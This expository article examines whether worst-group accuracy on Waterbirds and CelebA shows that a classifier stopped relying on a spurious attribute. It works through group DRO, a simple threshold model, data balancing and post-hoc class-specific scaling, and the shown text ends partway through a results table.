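# Worst-group accuracy as evidence that a spurious correlation was removed

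## Groups, spurious attributes and the accuracy figures built on them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a label and another property of the input that holds in the training data but does not define the label. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a program that learns to sort waterbirds from landbirds can score well by using the scenery, but this cue fails when the correlation does not hold, as with a duck in a forest. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), cites a medical case in which neural networks for recognizing pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of learning the signs of the disease.

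The bird is the core feature here, the part of the input that defines the label, and the background is the spurious attribute. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In Ye and colleagues' formal definition, the same attribute value occurs with more than one label, so a model that predicts from the attribute alone must get some examples wrong. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

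Researchers have proposed many corrections for spurious correlations, and they mostly judge them by worst-group accuracy (WGA). They reason that a model that relies on the background will mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds, which lowers accuracy on that group, so if a correction raises that accuracy, the model has stopped using the background or uses it less. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, write that optimizing WGA is relevant because it "reduces the reliance" of classifiers on spurious correlations. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, treat low WGA as the main symptom of a model that bases its decisions on the background. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, likewise say their method reduces reliance on spurious features,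 and support this claim with higher WGA.

If the test set is large enough, a higher WGA shows that the model now serves the worst-served group better. For someone who has to deploy the model, that may be all that matters. Whether the model stopped using the cue is a question about reliance, the degree to which changing the spurious attribute alone would change the model's score or prediction. If $s(b, a)$ is the score that a model gives to bird $b$ on background $a$, reliance concerns the difference between $s(b, \text{water})$ and $s(b, \text{land})$ for the same bird. WGA doesn't measure this difference, because it is the share of correct predictions within a single group.

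In practice, researchers move quickly from one claim to the other. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes a method for choosing a small training set that covers many visual concepts. On Waterbirds, the bird dataset described below, 18.8% of the images it selected were bias-conflicting, meaning that the background was not the usual one for that label, against less than 10% for the rival methods. The paper concludes that broader coverage "weakens the background shortcut". In its control experiments, random selection gave a WGA of 52.3%, and random selection with a matched mix of groups gave 63.7%, still below the paper's own method. With the same group quotas, taking the difficult examples gave 52.2% and taking the easy ones gave 64.0%, so WGA varied by almost twelve points while the group proportions stayed fixed. These accuracies don't show whether the model trained on easy examples used the background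 less or just learned to recognise birds better.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) put into their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For Waterbirds, they started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with species names and pixel-level masks of the birds. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, Places. The water scenes showed ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes showed bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

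In the validation and test sets, unlike in the training set, half of the images of each kind of bird have a water background and half have a land background. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups with more images, which they note was possible only because they were making the images themselves. In a typical application, the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, and tuning on validation WGA would be noisier.

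CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated traits. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender, from the annotation "Male", as the spurious attribute, and kept the official split into training, validation and test images. The correlation was already present in the photographs rather than constructed. Idrissi and colleagues count 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training set as blond. The test set has much the same skew, because more images of blond men could not be created to balance it.

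| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men with other hair | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
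| Women with other hair | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Luo and colleagues computed these counts from the datasets' metadata. The counts in *ExMap* (2024) match all of them, and those in *SwordBench* (2026) match for Waterbirds. The smallest test groups are therefore the ones papers usually cite, which are the 642 waterbirds on land and the 180 blond men. The group of waterbirds on water is tied with the first of these, also at 642.

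A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images and exactly half of the test images. Its accuracies on the four groups would be 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. Most writers have this case in mind when they treat low worst-group accuracy as a sign that a model relies on the spurious attribute, and that interpretation is correct for a model this extreme.

The Waterbirds test set has no pairs showing the same bird on water and on land, which limits what any accuracy on it can show. *HSFM* (2026) reports that CUB has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, and the Waterbirds splits add up to exactly these totals, so each photograph appears once, on one background. If the backgrounds were assigned at random, the gap between waterbird accuracy on water and on land still estimates the average effect of the background on classifying waterbirds correctly,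 but the lower of the two accuracies alone does not.

Some papers that report a Waterbirds or CelebA score used different data from the table or describe it differently. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a Waterbirds split whose validation set keeps the skew of the training set and has only 13 waterbirds on land. *HSFM* uses a CelebA training set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. It also lists 1,018 waterbirds on water, which leaves the Waterbirds training total 39 images short. Idrissi and colleagues list the usual Waterbirds training counts with the bird and background names swapped, so the group of 56 appears as landbirds on water. The swap doesn't affect their results, but anyone who copies the labels will describe the wrong minority group.

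### From group accuracies to a single number

Let $n_g$ be the number of test examples in group $g$, $n$ the total number, and $|G|$ the number of groups. The accuracy of a group is the share of its examples that the model gets right:

$$\mathrm{acc}_g = \frac{\text{correct predictions in } g}{n_g}$$

The common summaries differ only in how they combine these shares:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \mathrm{acc}_g \qquad \text{group mean} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g \mathrm{acc}_g \qquad \text{average} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

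Average accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test examples. This equals the mean of the group accuracies weighted by group size. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes the resulting problem that large groups dominate the average, so a model can do well on average while failing a small group. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the classes, here waterbirds and landbirds, and needs no attribute labels. *Change is Hard* (2023), a large benchmark study, notes that worst-group accuracy (WGA) becomes worst-class accuracy when each class counts as one group.

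Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 90% of landbirds on water, 70% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. These accuracies are invented, but the group sizes come from the Waterbirds dataset.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest of 99, 90, 70 and 95 | 70.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy | waterbirds: (70 + 95) / 2 | 82.5% |
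| Group-mean accuracy | (99 + 90 + 70 + 95) / 4 | 88.5% |
| Average over test images | weights 38.9%, 38.9%, 11.1%, 11.1% | 91.8% |
| Average with training weights | weights 73.0%, 3.8%, 1.2%, 22.0% | 97.4% |

A paper can therefore report an accuracy of 70% or 97% for the same model. If the model's accuracy on images of waterbirds on land fell from 70% to zero, the mean of the group accuracies would fall by 17.5 points and the average over test images by 7.8, but the average weighted by each group's share of the training data would fall by only 0.8.

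For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report that last kind of average, weighted by the training set's group shares. They had balanced the backgrounds of the test set by hand, so unweighted accuracy would measure performance on data where half of all landbirds appear in front of water. Average accuracy is supposed to measure performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, and the training weights restore that meaning. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the procedure, which is to pick the model with the highest WGA on the validation set, measure its accuracy on each test group, and average these accuracies using the training set's group shares. CelebA needs no reweighting, since blond men make up 0.85% of its training images and 0.90% of its test images.

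Not every paper follows the convention of reporting only a training-weighted average. *DRoP* (2024), a study of how far a training set can be pruned, plots that average for Waterbirds alongside the plain share of correct test images, which it calls the more standard computation. The training-weighted average fell rapidly as the training set shrank. The choice of average matters when comparing papers. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 97.3% and a WGA of 60.0%. *Change is Hard*, which weights all samples equally in its average, reports 84.1% and 69.1%, in figures reproduced by Park and colleagues. The second model has the higher WGA, but its average is thirteen points lower. The training runs also differed, but the weighting probably explains most of that gap.

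Papers also name these figures inconsistently, and "adjusted accuracy" is the most confusing name. *Change is Hard* defines it as average accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is the group mean, 88.5% in the example above. Other papers use "adjusted" for the average weighted by each group's share of the training data, 97.4% in the example. In Sagawa and colleagues' own tables, the word refers to a change to the training loss. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) calls the group mean "average test accuracy", and many papers call it "unbiased accuracy". "Balanced accuracy" in *Change is Hard* is a mean over classes. It equals the group mean on the Waterbirds test set, where each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, but not on CelebA. Studies that deliberately introduce a bias often pool the groups instead, and report one accuracy for bias-aligned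 examples, whose attribute agrees with the label in the usual way, and one for bias-conflicting examples.

### Ordinary training and group DRO

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary procedure, minimizes the average loss over all $N$ training examples. If $N_g$ of them belong to group $g$, and the average loss within that group is $L_g(\theta)$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, ERM solves

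$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\, L_g(\theta)$$

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training examples in the Waterbirds dataset, and blond men make up 0.85% in CelebA. If a model cannot fit every example, misclassifying these groups adds little to its average training loss.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, puts the largest group loss in place of the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

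The formula comes from seeking the lowest loss under the least favorable mix of groups, when the groups may appear in any proportions at deployment. A weighted mean is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the least favorable mix contains only that group. Sagawa and colleagues solve the problem by keeping a weight for each group during training. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight, so groups on which the model keeps failing gain influence. The procedure requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

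The 2019 experiments made worst-group accuracy (WGA) the field's standard metric. The experiments on the two image datasets used ResNet-50, a common image network, trained from pretrained weights. The table gives test WGA, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Training regime | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 60.0% (97.3%) | 76.9% (97.4%) | 41.1% (94.8%) | 41.1% (94.7%) |
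| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% (95.7%) | 84.6% (96.6%) | 37.8% (95.8%) | 86.7% (93.5%) |
| Early stopping | 6.7% (93.8%) | 86.0% (93.2%) | 25.0% (94.6%) | 88.3% (91.8%) |

Under standard training the network fits practically every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The largest group loss is then as close to zero as the average loss, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. But the network generalizes poorly, and ERM classified all 56 of those images correctly in training but only 60.0% of the worst group at test time. Sagawa and colleagues summarize group DRO as doing no better than ERM in this regime, which fits CelebA but slightly understates their Waterbirds result, where group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy.

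Regularization, meaning any restraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, changed the outcome. The experiments either raised the penalty on large weights by several orders of magnitude or stopped training after a single pass through the data. A network restrained in this way must misclassify some training examples. With ERM, the errors were concentrated in the rare groups. Group DRO prevented this but lowered average accuracy by one to three points under early stopping.

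The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the ERM baseline. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping is 79 points above ERM with early stopping, but 26 points above ERM with standard training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods over a wider set of options, ERM reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4% on Waterbirds, and 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA. Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA from plain ERM by choosing settings and stopping time by validation WGA. *HSFM*, in 2026, lists an ERM baseline of 30.6% on CelebA. A new method that scores 88% on CelebA would be 8 points above Idrissi and colleagues' baseline and 57 points above the one in *HSFM*.

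In another experiment, errors moved between groups. Models generalize less well on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's loss to make training favor them. With the strong penalty, WGA on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5% while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A still higher $C$ overcorrected, improving accuracy on waterbirds on land at the expense of landbirds on land. WGA is highest when accuracy is nearly balanced across groups, and a model can approach that balance by redistributing its errors as well as by making fewer of them.

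Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO can prevent models from learning spurious correlations that one specifies in advance. They base this on group accuracies, and did not test whether changing the background behind a given bird changed the prediction. The improvement for the rare groups is large and does not require an exact attribute. When they replaced gender in CelebA with lipstick and added four unrelated traits, making 64 groups, worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with gender itself and 37.8% for ERM. But the claim about what the network had learned is an inference from these accuracies, and later papers adopted that inference along with the metric.

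Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA is now around 90%. Park and colleagues (2025) reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. In *ProME* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues reported 93.1% and 89.3%, almost the same as the 93.1% and 89.2% of *HSFM*. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which uses vision-language models, reports over 90% even on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the label in training.

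## What a worst-group score implies in theory

A model simple enough to solve by hand is a good place to check the step from group accuracies to reliance. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the attribute $a$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The classifier computes a score

$$s = c\,y + b\,a + \varepsilon$$

and predicts "waterbird" when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Here $\varepsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, $c$ is the strength of the core feature, and $b$ is the reliance. If someone moved the same bird from land to water and nothing else changed, its score would rise by $2b$.

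The classifier gets a waterbird right when $c + ba + \varepsilon > t$. This happens with probability $\Phi(c + ba - t)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It gets a landbird right when $-c + ba + \varepsilon \le t$, which has probability $\Phi(c - ba + t)$. The four group accuracies follow:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | $\Phi(c + b - t)$ |
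| Waterbird on land | $\Phi(c - b - t)$ |
| Landbird on land | $\Phi(c + b + t)$ |
| Landbird on water | $\Phi(c - b + t)$ |

If $b$ is positive, the lowest accuracy is always in one of the two bias-conflicting groups, and the sign of $t$ decides which. For any signs of $b$ and $t$,

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \Phi(c - |b| - |t|)$$

WGA therefore rises if the reliance shrinks, the core feature gets stronger, or the threshold moves towards zero, and we cannot tell from WGA alone which of these happened.

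Park and colleagues prove that the worst-group error of a linear classifier on a network's features is $\Phi(\text{spurious term} - \text{core term})$, which matches the worked model at $t = 0$. Either reducing the spurious term or increasing the core term lowers this error, although they conclude that both are required. Their training loss rewards both changes, so their high WGA on Waterbirds does not show how much of the gain came from lower reliance on the spurious feature.

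### Reading reliance off the accuracies

The table gives group accuracies, in percent, for five settings of the model.

| $c$ | $b$ | $t$ | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | WGA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 69.1 |
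| 2 | 1 | 1 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Two classifiers can have the same WGA but rely on the spurious attribute to different degrees. WGA is 97.7% both with $c = 2$ and $b = 0$ and with $c = 3$ and $b = 1$. The second classifier uses the background, yet it has the higher group mean, 98.9%. A test set in which the attribute is as strong as in training cannot reveal its weakness, which appears only if the attribute becomes stronger in deployment, for example because new photographs show more of the scenery. If the background term triples, the second classifier's accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups falls to $\Phi(3 - 3) = 50\%$, while the first classifier's stays at 97.7%.

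A classifier can also have a low WGA without relying on the background. With $b = 0$, $c = 1.5$ and $t = 1$, it ignores the background but scores only 69.1% on waterbirds because its threshold is too high. Its accuracy differs between the classes, but not between backgrounds within a class.

Moving the threshold can raise WGA substantially without changing how the score uses the background. With $c = 2$ and $b = 1$, lowering $t$ from 1 to 0 raises worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 84.1%, a gain as large as many published ones, and experiments on real networks have produced gains in the same way. Changing the background still shifts every score by 2, but it flips fewer predictions. At $t = 1$ it flips the prediction for 47.7% of waterbirds and 2.3% of landbirds, or 25% on average, and at $t = 0$ for 15.7% of each. The model still uses the cue, although someone who cares only about final decisions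 could fairly call this an improvement in robustness.

WGA does support some inferences in this model. A WGA above 50% means that $c$ is larger than $|b| + |t|$, so the core feature outweighs the background, which rules out a classifier that uses only the background. A WGA of 90% means that $c$ exceeds $|b| + |t|$ by 1.28, but this doesn't bound $b$ unless $c$ is known. If $c$ and $t$ stay fixed, a rise in WGA must come from lower reliance on the background, but retraining a network can change all three. For a given $c$, WGA is highest when $b = 0$ and $t = 0$. A method that reached this maximum would therefore have removed the reliance, but a ten-point gain that fell short of it could come from changes in $c$ or $t$.

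The full set of group accuracies is more informative than its minimum. Within one class, $c$ and $t$ cancel:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{aligned}}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{conflicting}})\right]$$

This gives $b = 1$ in both of the last two rows of the table, as it should. The plain gap in percentage points, by contrast, shrinks from 47.7 to 15.7 for waterbirds when only the threshold changes.

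*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies for all four Waterbirds groups, from models selected by validation WGA. With ordinary training, accuracy on one kind of bird was 99.0% on its usual background and 86.6% on the other background. For the other kind of bird, the figures were 95.8% and 86.0%. After training on a subsample with equal groups, they were 90.8% and 89.0% for the first kind, and 91.4% and 91.3% for the second. WGA therefore rose by three points, from 86.0% to 89.0%. A rough use of the formula gives a fall in reliance from 0.60 to 0.05 for the first kind of bird and from 0.32 to 0.00 for the second, while the core strength fell from about 1.55 to 1.32. If the worked model is roughly right, balancing removed most of the reliance, but a weaker core signal offset most of the resulting gain in WGA. The fit is not exact, as a single $b$ should have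 given the same value for both kinds of bird.

### Groups that differ in difficulty

The calculation assumes that the core feature is equally clear in every group. Suppose instead that $b = 0$ and $t = 0$, with $c = 2$ in three groups but $c = 1$ for waterbirds on land, perhaps because grass hides their feet. Accuracy is then 84.1% in that group and 97.7% in the others. The WGA is the same as that of the classifier with $c = 2$ and $b = 1$, and there is also a gap within the waterbird class, although the background has no influence on the score. For these accuracies, the formula would give a reliance of 0.5 instead of the correct value of 0.

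Conversely, a model can rely on the spurious feature and still score equally well on every group. For example, if $b = 1$ and the core strength is 3 in the bias-conflicting groups and 1 in the bias-aligned groups, every group scores 97.7%. The pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds reduce such differences in core strength somewhat, although a brown bird may still be harder to see against a forest than against a lake. CelebA has no such safeguard, so blond hair may not be as easy to recognize on men as on women.

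Better training does not necessarily close such gaps. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study models that return the true probability of the label given the input, the best that any model could do. They examine several ways subgroups can differ and find that optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of them. Their subgroups are groups of people, such as ethnic groups, rather than combinations of label and attribute, but two of their cases apply directly to such combinations.

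Under label shift, the subgroups differ only in how common the label is. Overall accuracy can then differ between subgroups, but accuracy on examples with the same label does not, provided that the model does not receive subgroup membership as an input. Worst-group accuracy already compares examples with the same label, since each group has a single label. Under presentation shift, the same label looks different in different subgroups. The optimal model can then do worse on one group than on another, even when both groups have the same label.

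For cases like these, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation that reweights the whole population so that a chosen variable, such as the label or the inputs, has the same distribution as in the subgroup. It then compares performance on the reweighted population with performance on the subgroup. If the difference disappears, the chosen variable explains it. They warn that the procedure can mislead when the model is poor. If the subgroups differ only in their inputs, a model that never receives subgroup membership will show no difference after reweighting by inputs, however bad it is.

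Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give conditions under which a model that does not rely on the spurious attribute must perform equally across groups with the same label. They assume that the label and the attribute both affect the input, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. They also assume that the label affects the input only through features that the attribute does not affect, and that these features can be recovered from the input. Under these conditions, a predictor that ignores the attribute has the same expected loss however strongly the label and attribute are correlated at test time. The overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, and changing the correlation only shifts weight between groups with the same label, so it has no effect if those groups have equal losses.

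They also describe a heart condition for which the assumptions fail, because the core feature looks very different in a child's electrocardiogram than in an adult's. They consider the assumptions plausible for pneumonia and sex, because the two interact little in an X-ray.

Sun and colleagues conclude that, under much the same conditions, the best predictor for balanced data has equal losses across attribute values within each label. It need not have the lowest worst-group loss, since one label may be harder than the other. But a spurious correlation does not cause the higher loss in its worst group. The classifier with $b = 0$ and $t = 1$ in the table above is an example.

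Equal accuracies within each class do not rule out reliance on the attribute either, even if every group is equally difficult. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a model without reliance as one whose prediction for each example would stay the same if only the attribute changed. The paper proves that when the label is a cause of the input, as in the X-ray example, such a model has the same distribution of scores for every attribute value within a label. A model can meet this condition and still rely on the attribute, partly because the condition compares whole groups, while the definition applies to each example.

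The worked model illustrates the gap if a water background raises the score of half the birds by 1 and lowers that of the other half by 1, regardless of label, with the reverse on land. With $c = 2$ and $t = 0$, every group then has accuracy $\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(1) = 92.0\%$, yet changing the background would move every bird's score by 2. Veitch and colleagues call the gap a fundamental restriction of observational data, in which each example appears with only one value of the attribute, as in the Waterbirds test set.

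### Simulated data without the cue

Worst-group accuracy is better evidence when researchers control how the groups differ. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines why very large models often do badly on the worst group. The researchers trained a small image network on CelebA at increasing widths, giving each group equal weight in the training loss. Worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image, although the wider networks had lower average error.

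To find the cause, they generated artificial data with the same behavior. Each of the 3,000 training points had 100 core coordinates that carried the label and 100 spurious coordinates that carried the attribute. The label and attribute agreed in 90% of the points. The noise in the core coordinates had 100 times the variance of the noise in the spurious ones. An ideal classifier that used only the core coordinates would therefore misclassify about 16% of the points in every group, while the attribute could be read almost perfectly from the spurious coordinates. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. For very large models, the worst-group error levelled off at around 55%.

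Sagawa and colleagues then replaced the spurious coordinates with noise centered on zero. The harm from model size disappeared, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error. The harm also disappeared when they kept the attribute but made the groups equal in size. So the large models' high worst-group error came from their use of the attribute, and WGA correctly tracked that reliance.

This is good evidence because the experiment changed the cue itself instead of inferring its role from accuracies. The artificial data also satisfy the worked model's conditions by construction. The groups differ only in label and attribute, so the core feature is equally clear in all of them, and the two classes are the same size, so class imbalance does not shift the threshold. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real groups can differ in other ways, such as in how many labels are wrong. They carried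 out the replacement only on artificial data.

They explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorize. A large model can fit any training point by using the noise specific to that point, but training favors solutions that do this for as few points as possible. A model that uses the attribute has to memorize only the minority examples, where the attribute predicts the wrong label, while a model that uses the noisier core feature has to memorize a fixed share of all examples. When the minority is small enough, using the attribute requires less memorization.

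"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that adding noise features to a linear model can raise its worst-group error. When the majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. In a comparable setting without the noise features, the error is below one quarter.

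The result concerns training with reweighted groups and does not mean that large models generally rely more on spurious attributes. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of image and language models under ordinary training and found that larger models did not reduce worst-group accuracy and sometimes improved it. Larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds.

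### Why discarding majority data helps

If the problem is how much a network has to memorize, removing majority examples should help, because a network that relies on the core feature then has less to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network.

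More data normally means lower error, but Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that discarding data can reduce worst-group error for linear classifiers that maximize the margin. These classifiers place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points of both classes, so only the most extreme points determine it. A larger sample tends to contain points that are more extreme. For example, the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9.

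The first case is class imbalance, with a single feature, 10,000 landbirds and 100 waterbirds. The boundary lies halfway between the highest landbird and the lowest waterbird. The landbirds reach about 1.3 further towards the other class than the waterbirds do, so the boundary moves about 0.7 towards the waterbirds. In the notation of the worked model, $t = 0.7$ and $b = 0$. Discarding 9,900 landbirds brings $t$ back to around zero and improves accuracy on the worst class, even though the model never relied on a spurious feature.

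With balanced classes and imbalanced groups, the extra reach of the majority groups tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if this extra reach is large enough compared with the effect of the attribute on the features, the classifier gives weight to the spurious feature. Training on groups of equal size then gives a lower worst-group error with high probability. They also prove that the classifier with the best possible WGA in this setting gives the spurious feature no weight. Here a gain in WGA does reflect less reliance on the attribute.

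Discarding data can raise worst-group accuracy either by correcting the decision threshold or by reducing reliance on the spurious feature, depending on whether the classes or the groups were imbalanced. Both are imbalanced in Waterbirds and CelebA, so a gain on either dataset may combine the two effects.

The proofs assume that a linear boundary can perfectly separate the training data and that all groups have the same symmetric distribution around different centers, which again makes the core feature equally clear in every group. They also assume that the distribution has tails like those of a normal distribution. For uniform data, which have a hard edge, the most extreme points in a large sample are barely further out than those in a small one, so discarding examples brings no benefit.

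Chaudhuri and colleagues checked the theory on features from trained networks. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised WGA from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly the same when they reduced the features to four dimensions, where their theory applies best, and the feature distributions did have tails. But the theory probably explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In their result for imbalanced classes, the worst-class error of ordinary training lies between one divided by the size of the small class and one divided by the size of the large class. For classes of 100 and 10,000, this error is at most about 1%, while the worst-group error on Waterbirds before balancing was 37%.

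Conclusions about discarding data change with the assumptions. When the data are separable, a linear model converges to the same boundary whatever weights the groups receive, so reweighting doesn't help but discarding data can. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, prove that with unlimited data the two approaches have the same optimum for any loss function. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds weighting better than discarding for last-layer retraining with imbalanced classes. Discarding data led to much higher error in both classes, and the difference grew with the number of features per example.

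More recent experiments also cast doubt on whether the maximum margin explains the gains in real networks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) expected it to explain why retraining the last layer on held-out data improves WGA. They found that the retrained layer approaches the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and that the size of the margin predicts group accuracy poorly. The group balance of the held-out data mattered far more. When it matched that of the original training set, retraining did not improve on ordinary training.

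## Experiments that move only the decision threshold

Last-layer retraining still changes some of a network's weights. A stricter experiment keeps every weight fixed and changes only the threshold that turns scores into predictions. If WGA still rises, the network cannot have learned to use the spurious attribute less, because its weights are unchanged.

### One constant per class

Class-specific scaling starts from a trained classifier that gives each image one score per class, for example 0.2 for "blond" and 0.8 for "not blond". The experimenter multiplies each class's score by a constant and predicts the class with the larger product. With constants of 5 and 1, the products are 1.0 and 0.8, so the prediction changes to "blond". The experimenter tries many constants on a validation set with group labels, keeps the ones that give the highest worst-group accuracy, and uses the same constants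 on the test set.

With two classes, only the ratio $w$ of the two constants matters. If $p$ is the probability of "blond", the classifier now predicts "blond" when

$$wp > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

A ratio of 5 therefore lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.17. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities by constants is equivalent to adding the logarithm of each constant to the network's raw class scores. Every image gets the same addition, so the images keep their order from least to most blond, and changing the spurious attribute in an image moves its raw score by the same amount as before. Only the number of predictions flipped by changing the attribute can differ, as in the hand-worked example with the birds.

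Wei and colleagues also prove that this correction is the right one when class proportions may change after training and the goal is the lowest loss under the least favorable change within some limit. The best classifier then multiplies the true probability of each class by a constant. This result concerns only how common the classes are and does not involve the spurious attribute.

*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) applied the correction to models already trained with existing methods. On CelebA, with the small image network ResNet-18, scaling raised the WGA of ERM from 34.5% to 82.8%. The WGA of group DRO rose only from 88.4% to 89.7%, presumably because its training had already put the threshold near the best place. Scaling both models reduced group DRO's lead from 53.9 points to 6.9.

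In their main tables, Seo and Han tune the constants separately for each metric. The WGA and the average accuracy in one row therefore come from different thresholds, and no single classifier has both. Their appendix gives the two figures at the same threshold. The ERM model has a WGA of 45.0% and an average accuracy of 95.8% at one setting, and 82.1% and 92.2% at another. Moving from the first setting to the second adds about 720 errors overall on the CelebA test set. If blond men are the worst group at the first setting, the model also classifies at least 67 more of the 180 blond men correctly at the second.

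An earlier version of the paper, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, says that the gains of existing methods "mainly come from trade-offs" with average accuracy. The later abstract says that the gains often come with lower average accuracy. The later wording is easier to defend because group DRO keeps a lead on CelebA after scaling, and scaling has a much smaller effect on Waterbirds.

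### Why Waterbirds responds less

Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment on both datasets with a larger network, ResNet-50, and a single constant for one of the two classes. The table shows their results beside those of Seo and Han. The last column gives the share of the gap between ERM and unscaled group DRO that scaling closed.

| Dataset and study | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Share closed |
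|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, Seo and Han | 34.5% | 82.8% | 88.4% | 90% |
| CelebA, Wei and colleagues | 44.9% | 79.4% | 88.2% | 80% |
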